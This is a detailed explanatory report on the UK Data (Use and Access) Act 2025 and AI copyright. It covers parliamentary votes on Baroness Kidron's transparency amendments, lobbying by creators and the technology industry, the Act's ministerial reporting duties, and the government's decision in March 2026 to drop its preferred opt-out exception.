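Support in the Lords for Kidron's amendments fell from 289 votes on 19 May to 242 on 2 June and 221 on 4 June, although the PPA, the trade body for magazine publishers, reported after the 2 June vote that it had grown. The government's vote hardly changed, so most of the fall came from Kidron's supporters staying away rather than siding with ministers. On 4 June she had 40 fewer Conservative votes than on 19 May, 16 fewer from crossbenchers and 13 fewer from Labour.

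The Conservative front bench had decided against prolonged ping-pong between the two Houses. On 2 June Lord Parkinson said he had followed Kidron's campaign "with great admiration" and that the issue had "never been a question of party politics", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Parkinson, Camrose and True do not appear in either voting list for that day. Their party did not stop others from voting, and UK Parliament lists 95 Conservatives who voted for 49F. They included the former prime minister Baroness May of Maidenhead, whose government had given way to peers in 2018 over a draft environment bill. The only Conservative to vote against Kidron in any of the five votes was Baroness Wyld, who did so on 2 June after supporting her twice in May.

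Labour peers had more reason than most to feel uncomfortable, because their party had supported Kidron when in opposition. She reminded the House on 2 June that she had first proposed a copyright amendment to a competition bill under the Conservatives. Westminster Brief records that in January 2024 Baroness Jones, then in opposition, hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". In the 2 June debate, a peer challenged any Labour backbencher to support the government. Lord Liddle spoke in its support that day.

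The Labour rebellion peaked at 18 peers on 19 May. Five of them had voted with the government a week earlier. By 4 June, according to UK Parliament, three of the 18 were still voting for Kidron, three had switched to the government, and 12 did not vote. Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, gave one explanation that week in the charity's *Indefensible?* (2025). She said some Labour peers, particularly former MPs, had drifted away because they felt the Lords had gone far enough and should respect the elected House.

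Her explanation fits Lord Knight, who switched, and Lord Brennan, who voted for 49F on 2 June but not on 4 June. It doesn't fit Lord Rooker, who had been an MP for longer than either and kept voting for Kidron to the end. Baroness Bakewell, the broadcaster, moved in the opposite direction from most of her colleagues, opposing 49D in May and voting to insist on 49F in June.

### The Commons votes

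| Date in 2025 | Question | With the government | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | New Clause 2 | 287 | 88 | 199 |
| 14 May | Rejecting 49B | 297 | 168 | 129 |
| 22 May | Rejecting 49D | 195 | 124 | 71 |
| 3 June | Rejecting 49F | 317 | 185 | 132 |
| 10 June | Insisting on rejecting 49F, with alternatives | 303 | 189 | 114 |

The vote-tracking website Beyond the Vote gives 297 votes for the government on 14 May, while TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) gives 294. The 10 June figure comes from TheyWorkForYou, so it may also be a little low. The Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2025) published the same totals for 3 June as Beyond the Vote.

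New Clause 2 was a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore the January rule that crawlers and AI models must comply with UK copyright law. Only 88 MPs voted for it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025). The Conservatives had about 120 MPs, so most of them cannot have been among the 88. They came to support such measures late, since their own government had once planned a broad copyright exception for commercial data mining. Within a week they were voting against ministers, and the opposition vote nearly doubled.

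The government's majority dropped to 71 on 22 May, but this had little to do with copyright. About half of all MPs did not vote that day, a Thursday just before the Whitsun recess, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

By 10 June Kidron had the support of an unusual range of parties. Conservatives, Liberal Democrats, Scottish and Welsh nationalists, Greens, Democratic Unionists and Reform UK all voted against the government, and no member of an opposition party voted with it. TheyWorkForYou lists 300 Labour MPs as voting with the government and none against. Another 101 did not vote, but MPs miss votes for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that they were rebelling. The absentees included the chancellor, the foreign secretary and Feryal Clark, a minister in the department responsible for the bill.

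In that debate, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer read out a parody of *The Gruffalo* in which a character refuses to deal with an AI until it has asked his author. He then told MPs that "transparency is fundamental to protect creative endeavours" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and mocked Chris Bryant for avoiding a timetable and a commitment to legislate. Several Labour MPs had also pressed Bryant to go further, but they did not vote for the amendments on 10 June.

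### Artists, newspapers and trade bodies

The campaign outside Parliament began as opposition to the opt-out exception, before any of Kidron's amendments had passed. Publishers, newspapers, music companies, picture agencies and groups representing authors and photographers launched the Creative Rights in AI Coalition in December 2024, the day before the government opened its consultation. They wanted developers to ask permission to use their work, pay for it and disclose what they had used. These organisations don't always agree. A novelist and a publisher, for example, can disagree about who should receive the licence fee, but neither earns anything from an unlicensed copy, so they had a reason to postpone that argument.

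Sir Paul McCartney criticised the opt-out plan in a BBC interview a few days before the January vote. The Hansard Society's *Welfare cap breached by £8.6 billion* (2025) described the result of the vote as good news for him.

On 25 February, the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers printed the same cover with the slogan "Make It Fair". The News Media Association, which represents them, organised the campaign and asked readers to write to their MPs. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album of recordings of empty studios the same day. Its track titles, read in order, formed a demand that the government not legalise music theft.

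Newspapers were especially useful allies because they could put the campaign on their front pages. They were also lobbying for their own income, so readers had reason to treat their coverage of the dispute with some caution. The same caution applies to the Lords debate, where Lord Black spoke and voted on a question that directly affected the *Telegraph*. Peers must declare such interests but can still vote.

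The best-known intervention was an open letter on the weekend before the vote of 12 May, in which more than 400 artists and others from the creative industries asked the prime minister to accept Kidron's amendment. The signatories included McCartney, Sir Elton John, Dua Lipa and Kazuo Ishiguro. They asked for a specific clause on disclosure rather than a general defence of copyright. A week later John attacked the government on television, and the PPA (2025) quoted him as feeling "betrayed" by its plans.

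It is hard to show that any of this changed votes. The letter came out just before the biggest jump in Kidron's support, but nearly all the new votes that day came from Conservatives and followed a decision by their front bench. The case is stronger for 19 May, when she gained 28 crossbenchers and 11 Labour peers, although the way MPs had rejected 49B may also have influenced some of them. The campaign had a clearer effect on the consultation. Kidron told peers that the consultation had received about 11,500 responses, the vast majority from creative companies and individuals, and that rights holders had "overwhelmed the process".

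Kidron tried to keep the campaign from looking hostile to technology. She told Andrew Durbin in *Why Is the UK Giving Away Copyrighted Art to Silicon Valley?* that most creative people embrace technology in their work but that the terms AI companies were offering were "deeply unfair". A campaign statement that the trade magazine InPublishing carried in June was harsher, accusing ministers of lying to Parliament and of planning to "break copyright to benefit big tech". By then Jones was asking peers to avoid "the language of betrayal and conflict", and Fox thought the dispute had damaged relations in the House.

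### What the technology companies did

The developers had no comparable public campaign and very few supporters in the chamber. OpenAI and Google set out their position in the consultation. Kidron's written evidence to the Commons, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, suggests that lobbyists were also trying to persuade MPs. In it, she set out to correct "common myths" that she attributed to "tech lobbyists and others", and stressed that the January package would keep the existing copyright law.

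The most prominent person to argue against her in public was Sir Nick Clegg, who had run global affairs at Meta until early 2025. He said in May that requiring AI companies to ask every copyright owner for permission first would kill the British AI industry. Mark D'Arcy, Fox's co-presenter on the Hansard Society podcast, summarised him as warning that the big companies would stop working in Britain and that nobody could enforce such rules. Clegg was mostly attacking a requirement for prior consent rather than one for disclosure. He had previously led the Liberal Democrats, whose peers cast 282 votes for the amendments across the five divisions and none against.

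Smaller AI companies had a different concern, the timing of legislation. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology firms, told MPs in a hearing published by UK Parliament that the technical tools for managing copyright were not yet standardised and might not work together. If Parliament legislated before they were ready, she said, the largest players could "pay their way through" while start-ups struggled. Kidron also claimed to speak for small firms, and said British AI companies had worked with her "side by side, throughout". Both could be right, because a start-up that sells licensed data has reason to want disclosure, while one that trains on whatever it can find has less.

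Many of Kidron's supporters suspected that ministers were listening to someone more powerful. Berkeley told peers on 4 June that the government seemed to want to appease the American technology companies "and quite possibly President Trump himself", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. D'Arcy also thought ministers were probably afraid of losing a trade deal with the United States. This was a reasonable guess, given how closely the companies were courting the president, but neither Berkeley nor D'Arcy offered direct evidence. Jones called the charge that the government listened only to big tech "as unfair as it is unfounded", and said Bryant and Peter Kyle had also met representatives of the creative industries.

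On 9 December 2025, after the bill had become law, three groups representing the companies (the Startup Coalition, techUK and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025) inquiry. Nine of the ten members present, including Knight, had voted for 49D. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the session, had voted with the government in January 2025 and against it on 19 May. She was still campaigning more than a year later, when she made the musicians' case to readers of *Rolling Stone UK* in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). The newspapers also kept campaigning. Charlotte Tobitt (2026) reported in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* that by June 2026 they were backing a law against crawlers that disguise themselves, following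 a similar proposal in New York.

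## What does the Act oblige the government to report?

Sections 135 to 137 of the Act, which place no duty on AI companies, require the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology to publish an economic impact assessment and a report with proposals, as well as a progress statement if these two documents are not ready within six months.

The section numbers can mislead because the January package used the same numbers in the bill. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), clauses 135 to 137 then set out duties for AI companies, and clause 137 covered the disclosure of training data. The Commons removed all three, and the government's reporting duties now have those numbers. An article from early 2025 about "clause 137" is therefore about a disclosure duty on companies, while section 137 of the Act only requires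 a minister to update Parliament.

### The economic impact assessment

Section 135 began as Commons Amendment 45, a clause the government added on 7 May 2025. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Commons Amendments* requires ministers to estimate the effect on the UK economy of each of the four options in the December 2024 consultation, which ranged from leaving the law alone to creating an opt-out exception. The Secretary of State must also formally present the assessment to both Houses of Parliament.

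For each option, the assessment must cover the effect on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI systems, including individuals and businesses with fewer than 250 staff in both groups. This matters to writers and illustrators, many of whom are freelancers, because a large publisher's gains could hide their losses in a single total for the creative industries.

The section defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This broad definition covers software that analyses hospital scans as well as chatbots, and anyone who instructs such a system to produce something counts as a user. The assessment must therefore include benefits across most of the economy, which helps the case for looser copyright rules. But ministers must also work out the costs to copyright owners, which they had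 barely done when they announced their preferred option.

None of the four options that ministers must assess under section 135 was the policy many of Baroness Kidron's supporters wanted, which was to keep the existing law and add a disclosure duty. Ministers "may" assess alternatives but do not have to, so they could have complied with the section in full without estimating what that policy would cost or bring in.

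### The report and its proposals

Section 136, *Report on the use of copyright works*, is more demanding. It requires ministers only to "consider" the four options and any alternatives they think appropriate, but on five other subjects they must also make proposals.

Ministers must make proposals on technical measures and standards for controlling how developers obtain and use copyright works. The section gives the example of metadata, the information attached to a file, which could include a photographer's name and terms. Ministers must also make proposals on how copyright affects developers' access to data, on what developers disclose about the works they use and how they obtain them, on licensing, and on enforcement. Access to data was included mainly for the developers' benefit. The report has to cover licences granted by and to individuals and small firms, so ministers could not discuss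 only deals between large publishers and large AI companies.

In preparing the report, ministers must consider the likely effect of their proposals in the UK on copyright owners and on those who develop or use AI. They must also "have regard to" the consultation responses that arrived by 25 February 2025, which legally requires them to take the responses into account but not to do what most of them asked. Ministers can also use later evidence, and they can split the report into several documents as long as these together cover everything required.

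Section 136 probably did not require ministers to report on retrieval-augmented generation, although they could include it. The report is about the use of works to "develop" AI systems, and the Act defines developing as an activity involved in producing the system, such as designing, training or testing it. Retrieval-augmented generation mostly happens once the model is finished. Kidron's amendments 49B, 49D and 49F had all mentioned it by name, and it is one of the uses that news publishers worry about most.

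### Which words came in June

Most of the wording dates from 7 May. The June changes, which the government first offered to the Lords and then passed through the Commons, are in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Motions*. The table shows the May and June wording separately.

| Section | In the clauses of 7 May | From the June concessions | Last day to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
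| 135: economic impact assessment | Impact of the four options on copyright owners and on AI developers and users, including individuals and smaller businesses; 12-month deadline | Nine months in place of 12 | 18 March 2026 |
| 136: report | The four options; proposals on technical measures, access to data, disclosure and licensing; 12-month deadline | Nine months in place of 12; proposals on enforcement, including by a regulator; AI systems developed abroad | 18 March 2026 |
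| 137: progress statement | Nothing | The whole section | 18 December 2025 |

The most useful addition was probably the requirement in section 136(4) that ministers consider AI systems developed abroad, and make proposals about them, under each of the five subjects. The May text did not exclude these systems, but it would have let ministers report only on training in Britain, where the leading developers were not training their models.

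The government later described its reporting duties too narrowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Statement of Progress* (2025), which section 137 required, told Parliament that the report "must consider AI systems developed outside the UK", but did not mention that the Act also requires proposals on them. It also described the impact assessment as covering copyright owners and AI developers, leaving out AI users. The duties in the Act still applied in full.

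The addition on enforcement obliged Chris Bryant's department to make proposals on enforcement and to consider "enforcement by a regulator" in its report, an idea ministers had been resisting. The proposals did not have to include a regulator. According to Westminster Brief, when Bryant proposed the motion containing this addition on 10 June, he again told MPs that enforcing copyright was not a matter for the government.

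Section 137 adds the least, because its progress statement only has to describe how far ministers have got towards publishing the other two documents. It need not include findings or indicate which way ministers are leaning, and they would not have had to produce it if both documents had come out within six months.

### 18 March or 19 March?

The nine months run from royal assent on 19 June 2025, in a period "beginning with the day on which this Act is passed". In a statute, "beginning with" means that the first day counts, so the nine months ended on 18 March 2026. The six months for the progress statement ended on 18 December 2025. Under the original 12-month deadline, ministers would have had until 18 June 2026.

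Some law firms gave dates one day later. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* gives 19 March 2026 as the deadline for the report, and Hamlins' *How do we manage copyright law and AI* gives 19 March for both main documents and 19 December for the progress statement. Neither firm explains its calculation, but both probably counted nine months from 19 June to 19 March. That would be correct if the nine months ran "from" or "after" a date, because the first day would not count.

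People have lost cases over this difference. *Counting the days*, a planning law guide, describes *Barker v Hambleton District Council*, a 2012 Court of Appeal case about a challenge to a local development plan. The applicant had six weeks "starting with" the relevant date but counted from the following day, and so applied a day late.

Travers Smith's *Avoiding the Abu Qatada situation* describes how the Home Office made the opposite mistake. The cleric Abu Qatada had three months "from" a judgment of 17 January to appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. The Home Office insisted that the deadline was midnight on 16 April, which would have been correct if the three months had included 17 January itself. His lawyers appealed on 17 April, and the court accepted that they were in time.

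The government's progress statement promised the documents "before 18 March 2026" in two places, which literally means by 17 March, and "by 18 March 2026" in another. The government published both on 18 March, the date on its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was the last day the Act allowed, although the law firms put the deadline at 19 March.

Sections 135 to 137 were not yet in force when the bill received royal assent, because most of the Act takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations to bring it in. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2025* (2025), which Bryant signed on 21 July, brought the three sections into force on 20 August 2025. The reporting deadlines run from the date the Act passed, so the two-month delay gave ministers no extra time. But the duties became binding only when a minister chose to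 start them. A government that wanted to avoid reporting could have tried not to bring the sections into force, although that would have been hard to defend to peers who had given up their own amendments in return.

The government also used the deadlines to argue for ending the dispute. On 11 June Baroness Jones described the six-month period as "a clock that only starts ticking once this Bill has passed" (UK Parliament). She was right that every further round of ping-pong would have delayed the report.

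### What the duties leave open

Ministers could comply with all three sections without changing the law. They had to consider the four options but did not have to choose one, and the Act did not oblige them to introduce a bill. The sections do not require a debate or a vote on the report.

The duty to "make proposals" is also weaker than it looks, because the Act does not define a proposal or require one to involve legislation. On disclosure, for example, a minister could propose a voluntary code, more research, or a new offence for companies that conceal their training data. The minister could probably also propose doing nothing for now, as long as the report properly considered the subject.

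Ministers described their plans in stronger terms than the Act uses. On 4 June Jones told peers that the government would carry out the processes in the bill and then bring forward "legislation that both Houses of Parliament can have confidence in" (UK Parliament). A week later she said the report would contain proposals to give copyright owners as much protection as possible. But when the Conservative MP Sir Julian Smith asked Bryant on 10 June to confirm a timeline and a vehicle for legislation, Bryant replied that Smith "knows that I am not going to do that". Jones's statements were political commitments that peers could hold her to in debate but could not enforce in court.

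Amendment 49F would also have required ministers to produce a draft bill on transparency within three months of the report. If Parliament had combined it with the nine-month deadline for the report, the draft would have been due in June 2026. The amendment specified what the draft had to contain on disclosure and enforcement, whereas section 136 lets ministers decide what to propose on each. Ministers would also have had to send the draft to committees for scrutiny, while the Act lets committees decide whether to take up the report.

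Sections 135 and 136 also leave out the estimate of copyright infringement by AI companies that amendment 49F would have required. Ministers would need some idea of how much infringement there was to estimate what copyright owners were losing under the existing law. But neither the Act nor the amendment gave them the power to demand records from AI companies, so the estimate 49F required might have been mostly guesswork.

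In other respects the Act covers more than 49F did. Section 136 requires the government to address licensing, technical standards and small developers' access to data, which were outside the draft bill that 49F required. The government must address these together with transparency, as ministers had wanted. Kidron's supporters needed a wide-ranging report less, because they already knew what they wanted it to propose.

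Neither version would have given an individual author any information. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her book can read the government's report on disclosure, but she can't use sections 135 to 137 to find out what is in the company's dataset.

### If a minister failed to comply

The Act sets no penalty for missing the deadlines or leaving out a required subject. This is normal for duties on ministers, and the duties are still binding. Someone with enough interest in the matter, such as an authors' society, could have asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The court could have declared the minister in breach or ordered publication. Missing the deadline would almost certainly not have ended the duty.

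Courts enforce reporting duties. In 2022 the High Court ruled that a government report on meeting carbon targets lacked information that the Climate Change Act 2008 required, and ministers had to lay a new one before Parliament. A similar claim might have succeeded if the copyright report had not covered enforcement or foreign AI systems. A claim that the proposals were too weak would have had little chance, because judges generally leave policy choices to ministers.

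A court case would have been of little use against a delay of only a few weeks, because the government would probably have published the report before the hearing. Select committees and peers could have acted faster by calling ministers in to explain the delay. Ministers could also have asked Parliament to pass another Act extending the deadline or repealing the duty, but the bill would have had to go through the House of Lords.

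## Why did the government drop the opt-out exception in March 2026?

In the report required by the Act, published on 18 March 2026, ministers said the opt-out exception was no longer their preferred policy, though they did not rule it out. They cited strong opposition in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. Many AI developers, whom the exception was supposed to help, did not want it either.

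### A slow retreat

Peter Kyle began to distance himself from the policy on 27 February 2025, two days after the consultation closed, when he said he was "really open minded about how we move forward" (LBC, *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side*, 2025). In early May a source close to him told the *Guardian* that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option but one of several he was considering (Courea and Milmo, *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash*, 2025).

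On 22 May, the day MPs rejected amendment 49D, Kyle told the Commons he regretted naming a preferred option because "it appeared to some that I had taken a side". Alison Hume, a Labour MP, asked him to confirm "once and for all" that he had abandoned the opt-out. In his reply, recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he said he had believed that the opt-out could bring the two sides together but now accepted that it could not. He had conceded the main political argument for the opt-out but stopped short of abandoning the policy itself.

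Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025. On 15 December, three days before the deadline, she published the progress statement that section 137 required. The government wrote in it that it was still considering all the options. Four expert groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators, had each met only once, within the previous three weeks. Kendall (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*, told Parliament that many countries were grappling with the issue and that there was "no clear consensus".

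Kendall was more candid on 13 January 2026, when she and Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Kendall called it "a genuine reset moment", and Nandy said it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model". Baroness Keeley asked whether they would follow Australia, which had ruled out a new exception three months earlier. Nandy said they had not decided.

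Oliver Ilott, the senior official for AI in Kendall's department, explained to the Communications and Digital Committee why the opt-out was hard to design. Any effort involved in opting out falls on people like freelance illustrators, who have no technical staff, but if opting out is effortless, everyone may withdraw their work, and the exception no longer gives developers the material it was created to provide.

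Ilott also described a blogger who quotes a passage from a novel in a review. The page's code doesn't mark which paragraph is the novelist's, so a crawler that copies the page can't detect whether the novelist's opt-out applies. Nandy did not think such problems were necessarily insurmountable, but said that "we do not have a workable opt-out proposal on the table". In December 2024 the government had promised not to introduce the exception without simple technical means of opting out, and 13 months later it still had none.

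### How people answered the consultation

The UK government received just over 11,500 responses, 10,112 through an online survey and the rest by email. About 80 officials read them all without using AI. The progress statement gave the share of online respondents who preferred each option, and the March report updated those shares to take account of the emails.

| Option | Online responses only (December 2025) | Including emails (March 2026) |
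|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for all training | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| Opt-out exception | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| No preference | 1.5% | – |

People chose whether to respond, so these shares don't show what the public thinks, or even what creators in general think. Creative organisations had campaigned hard for responses, and more than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers. Officials counted each one separately. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured the opt-out exception or the broad one, but there were far fewer of them.

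The 88% figure is also hard to interpret. According to the UK government, many people who chose compulsory licensing were content with existing copyright law but wanted help enforcing it, above all through transparency. The consultation did not offer that combination, so they picked the nearest option. That option could also have applied British copyright rules to models trained abroad, and nobody knows how many of the 88% wanted that.

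In December the government said that the emailed responses generally reflected the same sentiments as the online answers. But if the March figures are shares of all 11,520 responses, a rough calculation suggests that only about three in ten emails favoured compulsory licensing and about as many favoured no change. People who wrote in their own words rather than filling in a form may have been less attracted to a new licensing regime.

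Still, in both versions of the figures, around nine in ten respondents preferred an option with no new exception. A self-selected sample can exaggerate opposition, but only about 350 of the 11,520 responses put the opt-out first, even though the government had hoped it would appeal to both sides.

### An impact assessment without a bottom line

In May 2025 Chris Bryant told MPs that the government would work out the economic effect of each option, but the impact assessment it later published did not estimate in pounds what any option would cost or bring in. The government said the evidence and the international situation were changing too quickly, and offered "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits" instead. It said it would produce a full assessment with any future legislation.

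The large figures in the document measure the size of industries, not the effects of policies. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion. The two figures overlap because £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, which include AI developers. The £126 billion that Baroness Kidron quoted to peers presumably had the same overlap.

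Officials projected that the AI sector would contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion by 2030, assuming growth of 10% to 40% a year based on the spread of earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. They also used OECD estimates to calculate that the use of AI across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. Neither range measures how much would depend on copyright law.

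Officials judged the options against two scenarios for what would happen if Parliament did nothing. In one, developers keep training in countries with looser rules and pay little for material on the open web. In the other, court rulings, new laws abroad or better tools for blocking crawlers push developers to buy more licences.

The effects of a British exception depend on American law. If developers can keep copying British novels for free in the United States, the exception costs novelists little, because developers would not have paid them anyway. If American courts decide that developers need licences, developers could use the exception to avoid paying by training in Britain. Britain would then attract more AI investment, but its authors would lose income they could otherwise have earned. Claimants had reportedly started more than 70 copyright cases over AI in American courts by then,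 and the main legal questions were still open.

The main findings were as follows.

| Option | Copyright owners | AI developers and users | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the law unchanged | More licensing, but the biggest deals may go to large owners | Little prospect of training general-purpose models in Britain; possible limits on smaller-scale development | Foreign law and blocking tools |
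| Require a licence for all training | Possibly more income, mainly for large owners | High compliance costs; some developers might delay or withdraw models | Whether the British market is worth the cost of the licences |
| Broad exception | Probably less income and less reason to invest in new work | The most helpful option for AI growth | Whether developers would move training to Britain, given its energy costs |
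| Opt-out exception | Possible gain or loss; the highest compliance costs of any option | More attractive than the existing law, less so than a broad exception | How many owners opt out and whether developers comply |

The effects of the opt-out exception were the least certain because they depended on how many copyright owners opted out, which the UK government found difficult to predict. The exception would work much like the broad exception if few opted out, but would be close to the existing law, with added paperwork, if most did. Owners would have to tag their works or keep updating robots.txt as new crawlers appeared, while developers might have to recheck their datasets before each training run. Small firms in both groups would find this hardest.

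Some of the more specific figures weakened the case for any exception. Only about 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risks over copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. About a third of British AI start-ups were reportedly considering relocating, but they mostly cited funding and access to larger markets. However, officials warned that even a small effect on AI use could matter because the possible productivity gains are so large.

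The best evidence for the developers' side was the fall in Britain's share of notable new AI models, from around 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. The UK government thought copyright was probably one barrier for British firms, along with energy costs and a shortage of computing power. Copyright law had not become stricter over those years, so it could explain the fall only because newer models need much more training material.

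Officials assessed only the four options in the consultation, which did not include the policy that many of Kidron's supporters wanted. The closest option was compulsory licensing, and much of the harm officials feared from it would come from applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, not from disclosure. Officials also noted that leading developers had not withdrawn their models from the European Union over its transparency rules, which suggests that disclosure alone would be much less risky.

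### Who paid for the studies

The government had little data of its own, so it relied on outside research, some of which interested parties had commissioned. The consultancy Europe Economics surveyed 500 people in the British AI sector for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies. 83% of respondents said that a transparency requirement would probably delay AI services or features in Britain. The government pointed out that the association's members largely support an exception. Respondents who would have to comply with a transparency requirement also had little reason to say that it would be easy.

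A study by the research firm Public First, paid for by Microsoft, found that 19% of British firms already did some text and data mining. Of these, 74% said outside data was essential to their business, and 39% said legal risks were holding back their use of AI. Officials could not tell how many of the firms citing legal risks meant copyright. They had the same difficulty with a survey by ACT, a trade body for smaller technology firms, in which nearly 60% of developers in Britain and the EU said regulation had delayed launches.

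A musicians' society reported that 99% of the creators it surveyed said developers had scraped their work without consent. But in a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% had identified AI training on their work and 63% were unsure. The second survey is easier to believe, because without disclosure most artists can't know whether their work was used. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spent only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, which it took as a sign of how much the market could grow.

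Academic research did not settle the matter. One cross-country study found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25% more on research and development where copyright law allowed fair use, but this was a correlation, and countries with flexible copyright may attract such firms for other reasons. In a theoretical model by the economists Yang and Zhang, the effect of looser copyright depends on how much material already exists. It can improve AI models without discouraging creators when material is plentiful, but when material is scarce it holds back later AI models, because people create less of what those models need. Officials had no measurement of which situation Britain was in.

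Think tanks also disagreed. The Centre for British Progress predicted that compulsory licensing would seriously reduce the use of AI in Britain, while the Social Market Foundation expected adoption "to continue apace" whatever the country did about copyright.

### What ministers decided

Kendall (2026) announced in a written statement that "the Government no longer have a preferred option". Some coverage went further, including the headline of Paterson (2026), *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform*. The law firm Osborne Clarke kept closer to the government's wording, telling clients that all options remained open.

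The UK government used firmer language about the broad exception than about the opt-out. It proposed "not to take forward" the broad exception "at this time", but said only that the opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers could still return to either option. They said they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the changes would meet their objectives for the economy and the public.

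The law is unchanged for now, including the narrow research exception in section 29A. Ministers also decided not to change the rules on models trained abroad, leaving that question to the courts.

In November 2025, the High Court ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that a model trained abroad could in principle count as an infringing copy when someone brings it into Britain, but only if it contains a copy of the work. Getty lost on this point because there was no evidence that Stability's model contained its pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal will not settle every question about AI and copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

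The government promised to study alternatives. The most popular in the consultation was a narrower exception, and the government gave the example of one for science and research. This would let a drug company use AI to search the journals it subscribes to for possible treatments, which it can't do under section 29A because that section covers only non-commercial research. The exception could exclude pirated copies and models that generate work that competes with the originals, so nobody could rely on it to build a music generator. Ministers also mentioned uses in the public interest, such as software that detects harmful content online.

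Another option was a broad exception that required developers to pay a levy or a fee set by law. The Indian government was consulting on such a scheme. British ministers were doubtful because copyright owners and developers often want exclusive deals, and it would be hard to set a price that both thought fair.

So copyright owners had not won permanently, and even a firmer promise might not have changed that. Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but a year later its government was considering an opt-out, according to a leaked plan reported in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

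Kendall also announced that the government would consult in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice, and set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. It would also review the tools creators have for controlling their work, including transparency about training, and start a working group on licensing for small creative businesses. None of these measures committed the government to legislating on AI training.

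### How well the reasons explain the decision

The opposition in the consultation is the most convincing of the reasons ministers gave. Kendall wrote that the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out, and added, "We have listened." But ministers had known about this opposition since the consultation closed, so it doesn't explain why they took another year to announce the change. They had promised to publish the report and the impact assessment first, and an earlier announcement would have raised the question of what they now preferred.

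The gaps in the evidence are a weaker explanation, because the government had even less evidence in December 2024, when it chose the opt-out. Its uncertainty is a good reason for not adopting any of the other options, but it can't be the main reason ministers stopped favouring the opt-out.

Waiting for other countries made more sense. The opt-out exception had appealed partly because it would bring British law closer to the EU's, but European courts were still working out what the EU version meant. A Hamburg court, for example, had decided that the EU exception covered copying pictures to assemble a training dataset. By waiting, Britain could learn from these cases without changing its own law.

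The responses from AI developers probably weakened the case for the policy more than ministers acknowledged in public. OpenAI complained to the UK government that each new training run would need a legal review to identify who had opted out since the last one, "creating a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Several developers thought the exception would make little difference to them if opting out became easy. The Startup Coalition wanted the broad exception, which it considered the only option that would bring Britain closer to its competitors.

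Creators, by contrast, worried that opting out would be too difficult. The Creators' Rights Alliance said it could be "impossible" for people with large numbers of works. The policy also raised legal questions, such as what would happen to a song if only one of its writers opted out. Some developers did support the policy, including Google, which wanted a modified version. But the government could no longer present the opt-out as a compromise, because the creative industries rejected it and much of the AI industry wanted something else.

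Ministers did not list the defeats in the House of Lords among their reasons for dropping the exception. In its report, the UK government mentioned the bill only to say that copyright had become "a key topic of debate" and that the debate had led to the reporting duties.

### Relief and disappointment

Publishers welcomed the change, according to The Media Leader's *Publishers welcome government walk back on opt-out copyright exception for AI companies*. The International Publishers Association attributed the change to "pushback from creators and negotiations with AI firms". In October 2026, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, recalled that many people in the creative industries had been relieved, but noted that the government had still not said what regulation it planned to introduce.

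That uncertainty also harmed creators. During the consultation, the Society of Authors told the UK government that the proposals were themselves hurting the market for licences. A developer has less reason to pay to license a book this year if Parliament might let it copy the book for free next year. Dropping the preference made such a change in the law less likely, but ministers kept the option open, so a developer could still decide to wait.

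The decision gave technology groups neither the opt-out exception nor the broad one, and set no date for introducing either. In its consultation response, techUK, the sector's main trade association, had said that some of its members saw the opt-out exception as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. The IP Federation, which represents companies that own a lot of patents and other intellectual property, had urged ministers to introduce it "without delay". OpenAI had wanted the broad exception and said that companies needed legal certainty before they invested billions of pounds.

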